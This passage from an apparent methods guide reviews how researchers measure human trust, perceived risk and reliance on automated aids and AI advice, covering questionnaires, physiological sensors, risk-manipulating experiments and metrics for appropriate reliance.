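Stuck, Tomlinson and Walker separate the two as situational and relational risk in their model of trust and risk in automation. From the limited research available, they report that perceived situational risk affects reliance on the automation and that perceived relational risk has a strong negative relationship with trust. The model also links trust to risk-taking propensity, a person's general readiness to take risks. Measuring this trait helps a researcher distinguish users who trust the automation from users who readily take risks.

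Stuck developed and validated scales of situational and relational risk for her doctoral thesis, and an assessor should start from validated scales where she can. The following items merely illustrate the differences for the head-scan program:

- Situational risk: "A wrong decision about a patient like this could cause serious harm."
- Relational risk: "If I act on this program's report, I may send home a patient who is bleeding."
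- Risk-taking propensity: "I am comfortable taking chances when the likely benefit is large."

Agreement ratings don't separate probability from severity, and nobody can compare them with the actual risk. A question with a numerical answer is therefore worth adding, such as "Of 1,000 patients like this whom the program clears, how many do you think have a bleed?" If the true figure is 5 and most doctors answer 50, the assessor learns that most of them overestimate the risk tenfold, which she couldn't learn from a 7-point scale. She can ask separately how bad a missed bleed would be.

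The assessor should ask about propensity before the person first encounters the aid, and about situational risk before the person sees any advice, because advice such as "no bleeding" may make the whole case feel safer. Questions about relational risk make more sense once the person has some experience of the aid. If they concern a particular case, the assessor should ask them after the person sees the advice but before the person learns the outcome, since a doctor who has just learned that her patient is fine will find it hard to recall how worried she was.

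### What a link between trust and risk can mean

Suppose the assessor finds that doctors who trust the program more see less risk in using it. Trust may have lowered their perceived risk. Or perceived risk may have lowered trust, as when a doctor starts to dwell on the harm a missed bleed would do and begins to doubt the program. Both may also follow from beliefs about reliability. A doctor who hears that the program missed two bleeds last month may trust it less and see more risk in using it, without either change causing the other.

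The last possibility can produce a strong correlation on its own. For example, half of the doctors may have heard that the program is right 99% of the time, and rate their trust at about 6 and the risk at about 2. The other half may have heard 90%, and rate both at about 4. Across all the doctors, high trust then goes with low perceived risk, even if the two are unrelated within each half.

In *Watch who you trust!*, Distel, Koelmann and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 170 studies of trust in online government services. Many researchers assumed that trust influences perceived risk, while others assumed the reverse. Distel and colleagues blame this disagreement on vague measurement, such as asking people only whether using a service "is risky" without saying what might go wrong. They also describe a view of trust and perceived risk as "mirror images", in which trust is a person's estimate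 that things will go well and perceived risk is their estimate that things will go badly. On that view, the two are negatively correlated almost by definition. This is a problem for measuring relational risk, because "I can depend on this program" and "depending on this program is risky" nearly contradict each other, but it is less of a problem for situational risk.

Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, ran a large experiment that shows how hard the direction is to establish. Each participant chatted with a simulated financial adviser, which then recommended an investment. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of eight versions of the adviser, which varied in picture (a computer image or a human photo), name (a code or "David") and writing style (machine-like or human-like). Of the 1,430 people who finished, they kept the 1,256 who passed attention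 checks. Right after the chat, participants rated how human the adviser seemed, how much they trusted it, and how risky it would be to follow its recommendation. The trust questions separated cognitive trust (in the adviser's competence and reliability) from affective trust (in its warmth and goodwill).

Among participants who found the adviser equally human-like, each additional point of cognitive trust was associated with 0.32 points less perceived risk on the 7-point scale. Participants who found the adviser one point more human-like also had 0.22 points more cognitive trust. Multiplying these figures gives an indirect effect of 0.07 points less perceived risk per point of human-likeness, which is the basis for the conclusion that human-likeness reduces perceived risk through trust. The effect was somewhat stronger among people who said they knew little about finance.

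But among people with equal cognitive trust, those who rated the adviser one point more human-like perceived 0.15 points more risk. Overall, an extra point of human-likeness was associated with about 0.08 points more perceived risk. Affective trust had a small positive association with perceived risk, which disappeared in some of the analyses. All of these relationships are weak. The simple correlation between cognitive trust and perceived risk was −0.12, and the fullest regression model accounted for about 7% of the variation in perceived risk.

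The random assignment could have helped settle the direction if it had changed people's trust, but the differences between the eight versions in both kinds of trust were no larger than chance could easily produce. The versions differed only slightly in how human they seemed. The link between trust and risk therefore comes from comparing people who happened to trust the adviser more with people who happened to trust it less, and a model in which perceived risk affects trust would start from the same correlation of −0.12. Reani and colleagues accept that their results "suggest but do not prove" that trust reduces perceived risk. They add that the results at least show that trust alters how users judge the consequences of advice, but ratings from a single session can't show that either.

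The risk question may also partly explain why the correlation is so much weaker than the strong relationship Stuck and colleagues report for relational risk. The question covered the risk of following the recommendation, which combines the risk of the investment with the risk of depending on this adviser. A participant could trust the adviser completely and still consider the recommended investment risky.

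Better designs would change one thing at a time:

- To test whether trust lowers perceived risk, a researcher needs something that changes trust but leaves the stakes and beliefs about reliability alone. A friendly manner was a sensible candidate, but it failed in this experiment. She should ask participants how often they think the aid is right, to confirm that this belief stayed the same.
- To test whether perceived risk lowers trust, she can keep the aid and its record the same and randomly vary what participants stand to lose. This is the easiest of the three, and researchers have several ways of inducing risk.
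- To test the role of beliefs about reliability, she can randomly show people different records for the same aid and see whether trust and perceived risk both move. She can then give another group one detailed record and check that they agree on the aid's reliability. If those who trust it more still see less risk, different beliefs about reliability can't be the explanation.

Asking both questions repeatedly also helps. If trust usually changes before perceived risk does, perceived risk is less likely to be driving trust. This pattern doesn't rule out a common cause, because news of an error might affect trust immediately and perceived risk only when the next serious case arrives.

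### How questionnaires mislead

Some people tend to agree with whatever they read. On a questionnaire made up only of favourable statements, a person who answers 6 throughout gets a trust score of 6. On the Jian scale the same answers give 4.3, and the researcher can see that this person called the system both dependable and deceptive. A question such as "How much do you trust the program?" also invites agreement, because it assumes some trust. *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?*, by Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, examined whether the Jian scale biases people's answers, and Kohn and colleagues cite it as evidence of a bias towards positive ratings. An assessor can look for such effects by giving the statements to different people in different orders. If the averages differ, the order is influencing the answers.

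Ratings taken only at the end depend on memory and may also reflect opinions people already held. Reani and colleagues acknowledge the second problem and suggest briefly measuring trust before the task. In the study by Stapel and colleagues, drivers' answers to a trust questionnaire did not change significantly from before the drive to after it. Their spoken ratings of trust in the automation during the drive averaged 75% of the scale, while the questionnaire afterwards gave 61% for drivers who had used such systems before and 72% for those who had not. The questions differed, so memory may not explain the gap. But the questionnaires alone would not have shown the moment-to-moment variation in the spoken ratings.

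People may also report trust in something other than the advice. Körber's questionnaire includes the statement "The developers are trustworthy." A doctor might agree strongly because she admires the company, while thinking that its program reads older patients' scans poorly. If the researcher averages all 19 statements, the doctor's admiration for the company will hide her doubts about the program. Scoring each group of statements separately would show the difference. Another warning sign is a trust score that changes after news about the company, such as a lawsuit or an award, when the program and its record have not.

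Self-confidence can have the same effect. Stapel and colleagues asked drivers separately how much they trusted the automation and how much they trusted the situation. While the automation was on, trust in the situation averaged 84%, about 8 points higher than trust in the automation. The researchers suggest that drivers' confidence in their own driving explains the gap. A driver who is ready to take the wheel can feel safe with a system she doesn't much trust, and her answer to a vague question about trust would reflect that feeling.

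### What physiological measures add

Sensors can record a person's reactions without interrupting her or relying on her memory. Stapel and colleagues measured skin conductance (which rises with sweating), heart rate and, for most drivers, pupil size. Drivers also squeezed a pressure sensor with the thumb whenever they felt at risk, so the researchers could compare the squeezes with the other signals.

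Skin conductance responded most clearly to risky moments, but even that response exceeded normal variation in fewer than half of them. Heart rate rose only with hard braking. The researchers trained a neural network to recognise risky moments from ten seconds of signals, but it missed 36% of the moments when drivers had reported risk. Some of these errors may come from the reports, because half of the drivers said they had sometimes forgotten to squeeze the sensor and half said they had sometimes squeezed it late. But the signals also respond to excitement, effort and other kinds of stress, so a jump in skin conductance isn't enough to show that a driver perceived a risk, let alone distrusted the car.

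The study also doesn't establish how trust and perceived risk are related, because its discussion describes the correlation as strongly positive and its conclusion describes it as strongly negative.

Kohn and colleagues advise against using skin conductance or heart-rate variability as a main measure of trust. They recommend using eye tracking alongside questionnaires and records of behaviour when a person can watch the automation at work during the task. Eye tracking can show how often the person looks at what the automation is doing.

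## Testing how risk changes trust and reliance

Lee and See's definition of trust requires the person to be vulnerable, but participants in many experiments are not. They run a simulated factory with the help of an automated aid and receive the same pay or course credit however many mistakes they make.

When a wrong answer has no consequences for participants, differences in trust can't show up in their behaviour. By the checking rule, no check is then worth the effort, so everyone should accept all the advice. Suppose a participant thinks the aid is poor, but checking its advice takes 30 seconds. She will probably accept the advice to go home sooner, and a researcher who infers trust from behaviour would record high trust when she has very little. Asking participants about their trust only partly solves the problem. Their answers may show how accurate they think the aid is, but they have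 never had to decide whether to depend on it.

The loss also has to follow from the participant's own decision, as in Luhmann's definition of risk. Liehner, Brauner and colleagues (2021) make the same point in *Delegation of moral tasks to automated agents* and add that a decision-maker needs valid information about the probabilities. In their experiment, 43 people read about driving tasks in a city, a hospital or a warehouse, and chose whether to delegate each task to an automated agent or have it done manually. Both the setting and the level of risk affected their choices, although the situations were imaginary.

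### Ways of creating a loss

The easiest way to add risk to an experiment is with a cover story, in which the researcher tells participants that a mistake will hurt somebody, for instance that a convoy may drive over a bomb. Stories can include harms that no researcher could create, and the same participant can face a mild and a severe one within minutes. But participants have to imagine the loss, and some will do so more vividly than others. A more gruesome story may help. *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) cites a desk-based driving game in which players took manual control more often in extreme situations, some with burning cars or corpses on the road. Such material may distress participants who expected only a driving game, so there is an ethical limit to how gruesome a story can be.

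Some researchers give participants a personal stake by threatening them with a longer session. Chancey and Handley (2016), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, told one group that poor performance would extend the experiment without further pay. Sato, Yamani and colleagues (2019), in *Automation trust increases under high-workload multitasking scenarios involving risk*, told one group that they would have to repeat the experiment if they did badly. This method works with almost any task and needs no equipment. However, the loss is small, and participants can avoid it by leaving, since research ethics normally requires that they be free to do so at any time. Researchers who don't intend to carry out the threat are also deceiving participants.

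A researcher who puts money at stake can state the loss exactly and compare it with the time a check takes. She can pay participants for each correct decision and deduct something for each wrong one, or use real money in an investment experiment. But participants who lose a bonus are no worse off than when they arrived, and a researcher can't fairly take their savings. Ebinger and colleagues told drivers that half of their advertised payment depended on how well they drove, then paid everyone in full, so the threat worked only if the drivers believed something untrue.

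Researchers can use virtual reality to make people feel that they are in physical danger. Hoesterey and Onnasch (2023, cited by Ebinger and colleagues) had participants walk along a ramp that appeared to be high above the ground. Virtual heights can provoke physical and psychological reactions similar to those at real heights, even though people know they can't fall far in a laboratory. Frightened participants can take off the headset. For ethical reasons, Hoesterey and Onnasch excluded people with a severe fear of heights and avoided causing extreme fear, so researchers can't use this method to study how people behave when they are terrified. Long sessions in a headset are also exhausting.

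A crash in a driving simulator hurts nobody, so researchers often add a financial penalty. A simulator lets participants do a familiar task with familiar controls while the researchers record where participants look and when they take over. Researchers can also create heavy rain or make the car swerve, which would be unethical on a public road. Because the drivers whom Stapel and colleagues studied on real roads faced some real danger, the researchers could not deliberately increase it.

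### Cover stories with conflicting results

In an experiment by Perkins and colleagues (2010), participants planned routes with an aid that recommended one. A cover story described hazards on the road, and participants relied on the aid less when the hazards were worse. Ebinger and colleagues cite a similar result from a general decision task, where people relied less on automated suggestions when wrong decisions had worse consequences.

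Lyons and Stokes (2012) seemed to find the opposite. Their 40 participants chose routes for a military convoy, using an automated map of past attacks and the advice of a human. When an attack was more likely, participants relied more on the map. Some researchers took this as evidence that people favour automation when the risk is high.

A simpler explanation is that participants may have followed the map because they were checking the human's advice against it. He gave no reasons for his choice of route, and in the high-risk condition his advice always contradicted the record of past attacks. Participants who cared more about the convoy's safety therefore had good reason to compare his advice with the map and reject it. The results of Perkins and colleagues and of Lyons and Stokes are compatible, because the first study gave participants a recommendation from an aid and the second gave them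 a conflict between an aid and a person.

For *In Automation We Trust?* (2016), Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn gave 126 students a similar convoy task online. Each student saw a map of past bomb sites and insurgent areas that made one of three routes look safest. In a 30-second video, an intelligence officer recommended a different route. The students chose a route once, then answered questionnaires about their trust in the map and in the officer, their workload and their perceived risk.

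Students who perceived more risk trusted the officer modestly more, by 0.23 standard deviations for each standard deviation of perceived risk. Perceived risk did not predict trust in the map, but students who reported a heavier workload trusted the map less. The workload result is uncertain because answers to the different workload questions agreed poorly.

Pearson and colleagues contrast their findings with those of Lyons and Stokes, but the two experiments measured different things. Lyons and Stokes varied the risk and recorded which source people relied on, without measuring trust. Pearson and colleagues gave every student the same convoy and the same danger, and compared trust among students who perceived more or less risk. They did not analyse the routes the students chose. A student who found the story vivid may have felt more risk and also taken the officer more seriously, without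 either causing the other. Since the students rated both sources after choosing, those who had followed the officer may also have rated him higher to justify their decision.

Pearson and colleagues recommend measuring trust and reliance in the same experiment. This is sensible, because these studies do not show whether people who changed how much they relied on the aid also changed how much they trusted it.

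### When trust explains compliance

Chancey and Handley measured both trust and reliance in 88 participants, who flew a simulated aircraft while a signalling system helped them with another task. Each participant used the system at 90% and at 60% reliability. For some, its errors were mostly false alarms, and for others mostly misses. Only one of two groups faced the threat of a longer session.

False alarms made participants comply less but did not change how readily they held back when the system was silent. Misses affected what people did during silence but not their compliance. Many researchers had explained this pattern by supposing that people have two kinds of trust, one in signals and one in silence.

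To test that explanation, Chancey and Handley used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect on another occurs through a third. Suppose that extra false alarms lead people to respond to 20 fewer signals in every 100 and lower their trust by 2 points. Suppose also that, among people who had the same number of false alarms, those with 1 point less trust respond to 4 fewer signals. Trust then accounts for 2 × 4, or 8, of the 20 missing responses. False alarms cause the other 12 in some other way, perhaps by tiring people with interruptions. If false alarms didn't lower trust, or if lower trust didn't reduce responses, trust would account for none of the effect, however large it was.

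Trust partly mediated the effect of false alarms on compliance, but the evidence was against it mediating the effect of misses on what people did when the system was silent. Chancey and Handley concluded that the two behaviours do not reflect two kinds of trust. They also measured three parts of trust taken from Lee and See: beliefs about the system's performance, its process (how it works) and its purpose (why its designers made it). When they analysed each part separately, beliefs about purpose linked false alarms to compliance, but only in the high-risk group.

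Two earlier experiments partly fit this finding. Neither Bustamante (2009) nor Wiczorek and Manzey (2010) varied risk. Bustamante found that an aid's errors affected behaviour, but reported trust did not account for the effect. In Wiczorek and Manzey's experiment, trust did not link reliability to compliance. Hoesterey and Onnasch count both results as evidence that trust affects behaviour only when people have something to lose. But Wiczorek and Manzey paid participants according to their performance, so they did have something to lose. Either the payments were too small to matter, or risk does not fully explain the results.

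Chancey and Handley controlled who faced the threat but not how much each participant trusted the system, so people with more trust may have differed in other ways that made them comply. If the researchers divided the 88 participants evenly, only about 22 had each combination of risk and error type. Finding an effect in one group but not in another is also weaker evidence than showing that the two groups differ. In an earlier thesis, *The Role of Trust as a Mediator Between System Characteristics* (2013), Chancey concluded that other variables may predict people's responses better than trust does, and warned against defining trust as a type of behaviour.

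Sato and colleagues also used the threat of a longer session, but asked mainly whether risk changes trust itself. They built on an earlier experiment in which people trusted imperfect automation less when they had more work to do. Participants in that experiment had nothing to lose by performing poorly, which might have affected the result. When Sato and colleagues added a threat, it had no overall effect on trust, performance or where participants directed their attention, although the high-risk group reported slightly more trust than the low-risk group when the workload was heavy. The groups differed substantially in how much risk they perceived, so the small effect on trust can't simply mean that nobody believed the threat.

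### A ramp at 70 metres

Hoesterey and Onnasch varied the stakes for participants but kept the aid the same. Each of the 65 participants played an operator on another planet who had to restart frozen data clouds inside a tall mast. To reach a cloud, participants wore a headset and walked across the laboratory while seeing themselves cross a virtual ramp. The ramp was half a metre above the ground in the low-risk condition and 70 metres up in the high-risk condition.

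Six of the planet's seven atmospheric conditions damaged the ramp unless the participant first coated it with the right alloy. If she chose the wrong alloy, the ramp began to crack. If she then didn't turn back in time, it broke and she fell for a second and a half before the scene faded to white.

She could work out the condition from four readings, such as temperature and cosmic radiation. For 31 participants, an aid reported whether anything was abnormal and, if so, whether the cause was chemical or energetic, which reduced the possible conditions from six to three. These participants then needed two readings to complete the diagnosis. The other 34 had an aid that named the exact condition and the liquids to mix for the alloy. They could act on this recommendation immediately or verify it by opening the same two readings. If either aid reported nothing abnormal, participants needed all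 four readings to be certain.

Both aids were always right, but participants did not know this. Hoesterey and Onnasch told them that the aid was very reliable and that they should always verify its diagnosis for their own safety. Everyone completed 32 trials, in blocks of four that alternated between the two heights.

Participants perceived more risk on the 70-metre-high ramp than on the half-metre one. Those given a full recommendation verified it more on the high ramp, opening more of the necessary readings and taking about 43 seconds per trial instead of 39. Those given a partial diagnosis opened about the same share of the necessary readings at both heights. Reported trust in the aid did not differ detectably between the heights on an 11-item version of the Jian scale or on a single rating from 0 to 100%.

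Differences between the two groups also show that researchers can misjudge trust if they infer it from behaviour. After their first blocks, participants with a full recommendation scored lower on the trust scale than those with a partial diagnosis, yet they opened fewer readings. By the end, both groups reported similarly high trust. Hoesterey and Onnasch suggest that people who receive a finished answer see themselves as supervisors who should question it, whereas people who receive a hint see it as help with their own work.

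The group with a partial diagnosis had to open readings as part of its task at any height, so it is a poor test of whether risk increases verification. Its steady behaviour doesn't show that a partial diagnosis makes people less sensitive to danger. At 70 metres, the group with a full recommendation still opened a smaller share of the readings, although Hoesterey and Onnasch had expected the groups' shares to be similar. The gap shrank from 0.94 standard deviations on the low ramp to 0.69 on the high one.

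Participants with a full recommendation also verified less as the trials went on, but the decline was much smaller at 70 metres than on the low ramp. Perceived risk fell over the session too, especially at 70 metres, as people became used to the height. Hoesterey and Onnasch therefore suspect that danger would be less effective at keeping people checking in a job they had done for a long time.

They excluded three people who never verified the aid, although they were told to. Those three presumably had a full recommendation, since participants in the other groups could hardly do the task without readings. If so, including them would have made the average effect of height in that group about 8% smaller. A bigger limitation is that the aids never made a mistake, so the extra checks caught nothing and the experiment can't show whether people under high risk were better at telling right advice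 from wrong.

### Rain, swerves and a threat to pay

In a simulator study by Ebinger and colleagues, trust fell when risk was higher. They tested 40 drivers aged 19 to 52 who had little or no experience of automated driving. The simulated car kept its lane and speed on a motorway, so drivers could watch YouTube on a tablet, but they remained responsible for safety. The car acted for the drivers instead of advising them, and they relied on it by leaving the automation on and looking away from the road.

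All drivers first drove 33 kilometres in sunshine with automation that worked well. On the second drive, over the same route, heavy rain reduced visibility, the car swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times, and drivers believed that half of their pay depended on their performance. Eight times per drive, the researchers asked drivers how much they trusted the system at that moment, on a scale from 1 to 7. They also counted how often drivers took over and tracked their eye movements.

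| | Low-risk drive | High-risk drive |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Average number of times the driver took over | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Share of looking time spent on the video | 42% | 27% |

These are large differences, and trust and reliance changed together. Ebinger and colleagues conclude that drivers respond appropriately to risk. The drivers' behaviour was sensible, but it doesn't show that the risk in the situation lowered their trust. Ebinger and colleagues included the swerves to raise the risk by making an accident seem more likely, but seeing the car drift towards the next lane also gave drivers a reason to think that the automation was less reliable. Rain may also have made them doubt the car's sensors. Being 70 metres up, by contrast, gives a participant no information about her aid.

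The third drive gives some idea of how much swerves can lower trust without rain or a threat to drivers' pay. The car twice swerved strongly into the middle lane for about 20 seconds, near the start of the drive for half of the drivers and near the end for the others. Trust fell by 31% on average after an early failure and by 35% after a late one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Average trust in the second drive was 34% lower than in the first. The comparison is rough, because the second drive's swerves were much milder and the 34% figure uses trust averaged over the whole drive. Still, evidence that the automation was unreliable could account for much of the fall in trust in the second drive.

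Drivers regained their trust once the car behaved well again. Among those who had the early failures, trust was already rising 10 seconds after the second failure ended, and it recovered fully over the next two ratings. They watched the road more after the failure, but by the end they were watching it about as much as at the beginning. Ebinger and colleagues had told drivers that each drive used a different version of the automation, so that they wouldn't carry their opinions over from one drive to the next.

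Another weakness is that the low-risk drive always came first. Ebinger and colleagues reply that trust usually grows with use, so this order should have worked against their result. That is a fair reply about trust, but less so about the video, which drivers may have watched less simply because they were bored with it.

### Stakes in somebody else's finances

A recent study of financial advice at first seems to suggest that stakes matter little. In *Trustworthy FinAlnce*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) asked 285 US adults to each read four of eight short stories about people making financial decisions, and to rate one piece of advice for each story. Each of the eight stories had a different combination of high or low stakes, high or low external uncertainty (how much the result depended on unpredictable events, such as market movements), and advice that was easy or hard to verify.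 One low-stakes story was about renting a shared or a private home, and one high-stakes story was about going to graduate school. The advice was written in the style of an AI assistant, a financial planner or an online community.

Participants rated whether they would trust the advice in the character's situation, and whether they would feel comfortable following it. They received $3 whatever they answered, so the loss was imaginary and fell only on the character. The researchers measured intended reliance, not behaviour.

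Kapadia and colleagues then tested whether high stakes or high external uncertainty strengthened or weakened the link between participants' judgements of the advice, such as how clear, safe and knowledgeable it seemed, and their trust and intended reliance. None of these moderation tests was significant.

Stakes did make a difference. In the high-stakes stories, participants were more concerned about the safety of advice, by 0.44 standard deviations. They also trusted it slightly less and were slightly less willing to follow it, by roughly 0.1 and 0.15 standard deviations. The moderation tests, however, were of whether a participant who thinks that advice is unsafe loses more trust in it when the decision is about graduate school than when it is about a shared home. Those tests are inconclusive. Kapadia and colleagues rightly corrected for running several tests, but without the correction,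 stakes as a moderator of trust and external uncertainty as a moderator of intended reliance would both have passed the usual 5% threshold.

These results also do not contradict Chancey and Handley, who found that trust explained compliance only when participants faced a loss. People who have just agreed that they would trust a piece of advice will probably also agree that they would be comfortable following it, whatever the stakes in the story, since neither answer has consequences for them.

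### What the checking rule can and cannot explain

Several of these results make sense if people roughly follow the checking rule. Hoesterey and Onnasch's participants verified more on the high ramp without trusting the aid less, as the rule predicts when only the stakes rise. The rule can also explain why verification declined more slowly there. Each correct answer lowers a participant's estimate of the aid's error rate, but when a mistake would be worse, checking remains worthwhile at a lower error rate. Perkins and colleagues' participants may have relied less on their aid for the same reason. Ebinger and colleagues made mistakes more serious and made the automation look less reliable, so the rule predicts more monitoring. The swerves also gave participants a reason to trust the automation less.

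The rule also suggests why trust might predict behaviour in some experiments but not others. Suppose a check costs 1 and catches 80% of errors. Someone who thinks the aid is wrong 2% of the time should check if a mistake would cost more than 62.5. For someone who thinks it is wrong 10% of the time, the threshold is 12.5. If a mistake costs 5, neither checks. If it costs 30, only the more doubtful person does, and if it costs 100, both do. A researcher would find a link between trust and verification only in the second case. Similar reasoning applies to compliance, since responding to an alarm also takes effort. The threat of a longer session may have moved Chancey and Handley's participants from the first case to the second. If so, trust should stop predicting behaviour again when the stakes are very high, but none of these researchers tested that.

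But the rule depends on what people believe about an aid's reliability, and it doesn't explain why belief about the aid's purpose was the part of trust that mattered for compliance in Chancey and Handley's high-risk group. It also doesn't explain why students who perceived more risk trusted an intelligence officer more, or why Sato and colleagues' participants reported more trust when they had both a heavy workload and something to lose. Those participants may have had no time to check and become more favourable towards a system they had to depend on, but this is a guess about a small effect.

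Even where the rule fits, people may be slower and more careful about everything because they are afraid, rather than because they are weighing consequences. The height experiment can't rule this out. Participants with a partial diagnosis might have shown a general increase in caution, but they already had to open most of the readings.

A better experiment would vary the loss and the aid's record separately. Some drivers would face rain and a threat to their pay in a car that never swerves, while others would have sunshine and guaranteed pay in a car that does. The researcher would ask all of them how much they trust the car and how often they expect it to make a mistake. If the loss alone increases monitoring but leaves trust and expected errors unchanged, the checking rule is a good explanation. If trust falls while expected errors stay the same, perceived risk affects trust directly, and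 Hoesterey and Onnasch's participants may not have been frightened enough to show this effect.

Until someone runs that experiment, an assessor should be careful about applying a trial's results to a dangerous job if the trial involved no real loss. People will probably check more when they have something to lose, at least at first. But in the height experiment, participants skipped some checks 70 metres up, even though the researchers had told them to verify every diagnosis for their own safety.

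## Judging whether reliance fits the aid's reliability

To judge how well people rely on an aid, an assessor has to compare what they do when it is right with what they do when it is wrong. People who check an aid more often don't necessarily rely on it better, and an experiment with aids that are always right, like the one with the ramp, can't show whether they do.

Lee and See begin with trust rather than behaviour. They give three criteria for judging whether a person's trust fits the automation: calibration, resolution and specificity.

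Calibration is the match between how much a person trusts the automation and what it can do. The scan program misses a bleed in 5 of every 1,000 patients it clears. A doctor who trusts it as if it never missed one trusts it too much, and a colleague who trusts it as if it missed 50 trusts it too little.

Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. Suppose the hospital tries two programs, one that misses 5 bleeds per 1,000 and one that misses 50. If the doctor's trust scores for them are 5.2 and 5.0, her resolution is poor. Her trust may still be about right on average across the two programs, so an assessor who checked only average calibration would miss the problem.

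Specificity is how closely trust follows differences in an aid's reliability across its functions and over time. A doctor who trusts the scan program equally for all patients will trust it too much for those over eighty, whose bleeds it misses far more often. If a faulty scanner blurs the images for a week and her trust stays the same, it also fails to follow changes over time. Drivers in Ebinger and colleagues' simulator did adjust to such changes, losing trust when the car swerved and regaining it when the car drove well.

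Calibration is hard to test directly because no score on a trust scale corresponds to a particular error rate. An assessor can ask how many errors people expect, but that measures a belief about reliability, which is only one source of trust. Resolution and specificity are easier to test, at least roughly, because the assessor only needs to check whether trust rises and falls with the aid's reliability. A doctor whose trust perfectly matches an aid's reliability may still follow its bad advice when the waiting room is full, so the assessor also has to measure reliance.

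### Answering twice

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) argue in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that measuring appropriate reliance by how often people follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice mixes reliance with coincidence. A doctor who agrees with a correct report of no bleeding may have reached the same conclusion from the images. They also argue that it matters ethically whether the aid led someone to abandon a correct answer or the person would have been wrong anyway.

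They therefore use a procedure from research on human advice, in which a person answers, sees the advice and answers again. Researchers calculate several measures from the two answers:

- Agreement is the share of all final answers that match the advice.
- Switching is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the aid's answer.
- Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. Some researchers report each as a share of all initial disagreements, and others as a share of the wrong or right advice, so figures from different studies may not be comparable.
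- Relative AI reliance covers only the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the aid was right. It is the share of them in which she switches to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance covers only the cases in which the person was right at first and the aid was wrong. It is the share of them in which she ends with the right answer.

Schemmer and colleagues leave out every case in which a person's first answer matches the aid's advice. If the person keeps that answer, nobody can tell whether she relied on the aid or on herself. If the answer and the advice were both wrong and she then finds the right answer, Schemmer and colleagues regard this as collaboration, which matters for the final result but isn't reliance.

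Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out two drawbacks of this procedure. Many people at work see the advice before they have formed a view, and someone who has committed to an answer may cling to it. They study the simpler arrangement in which the advice is there from the start. Without a first answer to compare with the final one, an assessor can't calculate switching or either of the relative rates.

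### One hundred disagreements

Suppose two analysts at a bank, A and B, sort payments into genuine and fraudulent. Each gives an answer, sees a program's answer and answers again. Each initially disagrees with the program 100 times. As there are only two possible answers, one side must be right each time. For each analyst, the program is right in 60 of these cases and the analyst in 40.

| | A | B |
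|---|---|---|
| Switches when the program is right (60 cases) | 48 | 60 |
| Switches when the program is wrong (40 cases) | 24 | 12 |
| Total switches | 72 | 72 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Right final answers | 64 | 88 |

B accepts every correction she should and keeps 28 of her 40 right answers, while A gives up more than half of hers. An assessor who counted only switches would think that A and B rely on the program equally well.

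The two relative rates have to be read together, since people can raise one just by switching more or less often. Someone who switched 72 times at random would have rates of about 0.72 and 0.28. Random switching produces rates that add up to about 1, however often the person switches. B's rates add up to 1.70, but A's add up to 1.20, so A can tell good advice from bad only a little better than chance.

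In one experiment, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance moved in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that relative AI reliance was higher when explanations included examples than when they only showed which features had influenced the AI. That result alone would have made the examples look successful, but relative self-reliance was lower with examples than with no explanation. The uncertainty ranges were wide and the two comparisons had different baselines, so the results don't show whether examples made people better or worse at telling right advice from wrong.

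Accuracy can mislead in the same way. Schoeffer and colleagues show that it can rise just because people follow more advice. In the bank example, an analyst who switches at random in half of the disagreements gets 50 right. If a new screen layout leads her to switch every time, she gets 60 right without learning anything about which advice is good. Something like this may have happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where adding explanations to AI advice raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. The effect of explanations on how often people followed advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice, so there is no evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

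Cases where the analyst and the program agree from the start also matter. Suppose that each analyst judged 200 more payments in which her first answer matched the program's, and that she always kept that answer. Both were right in 180 of these and wrong in 20. Each analyst's final answer then agrees with the program's 91% of the time. Across all 300 payments, the program alone is right about 80% of the time and either analyst alone about 73%. With the program's advice, A is right 81% of the time and B 89%. So A does slightly better than the program alone, even though she gave up 24 right answers to follow its advice. Schoeffer and colleagues call this complementarity, and stress that people can achieve it without relying on the aid appropriately in every case.

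### When one error costs more than the other

Accuracy gives every error the same weight, but some errors can cost more than others. Suppose that in all 100 disagreements the analyst thought the payment was fraudulent and the program called it genuine. An analyst who accepts wrong advice lets a fraud through, and one who rejects correct advice blocks an honest customer's payment. The table gives total losses for three pairs of costs for these two errors.

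| | Each error costs 1 | A fraud costs 10, a blocked payment 1 | A fraud costs 1, a blocked payment 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | 252 | 144 |
| B | 12 | 120 | 12 |
| Always following the program | 40 | 400 | 40 |
| Never following it | 60 | 60 | 600 |

B does better than A whatever the costs, because she makes fewer errors of both kinds. But if a fraud costs ten times as much as a blocked payment, both would do better to ignore the program, even though B is right in 88 of the 100 cases. Ignoring it becomes better for A once a fraud costs more than twice as much as a blocked payment, and for B once it costs more than five times as much. If blocked payments are the more expensive error, A would do better to follow the program every time.

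An assessor should therefore report the two rates separately and weigh them by the losses in the job at hand. She also has to separate the disagreements by what the aid said, because the losses come from frauds and blocked payments rather than from accepting or rejecting advice. If the program had correctly said "fraud" and the analyst had said "genuine", rejecting the advice would have let the fraud through.

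### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance can lead to contradictions. Suppose a person and an aid disagree 100 times, and the aid is right in 90 of them. She follows its advice 95 times, and the advice is right all 5 times she rejects it. She gets 85 answers right and would have got 90 by always following the aid, which suggests that she follows it too rarely. But 10 of her 15 errors come from accepting wrong advice, which looks like following it too often.

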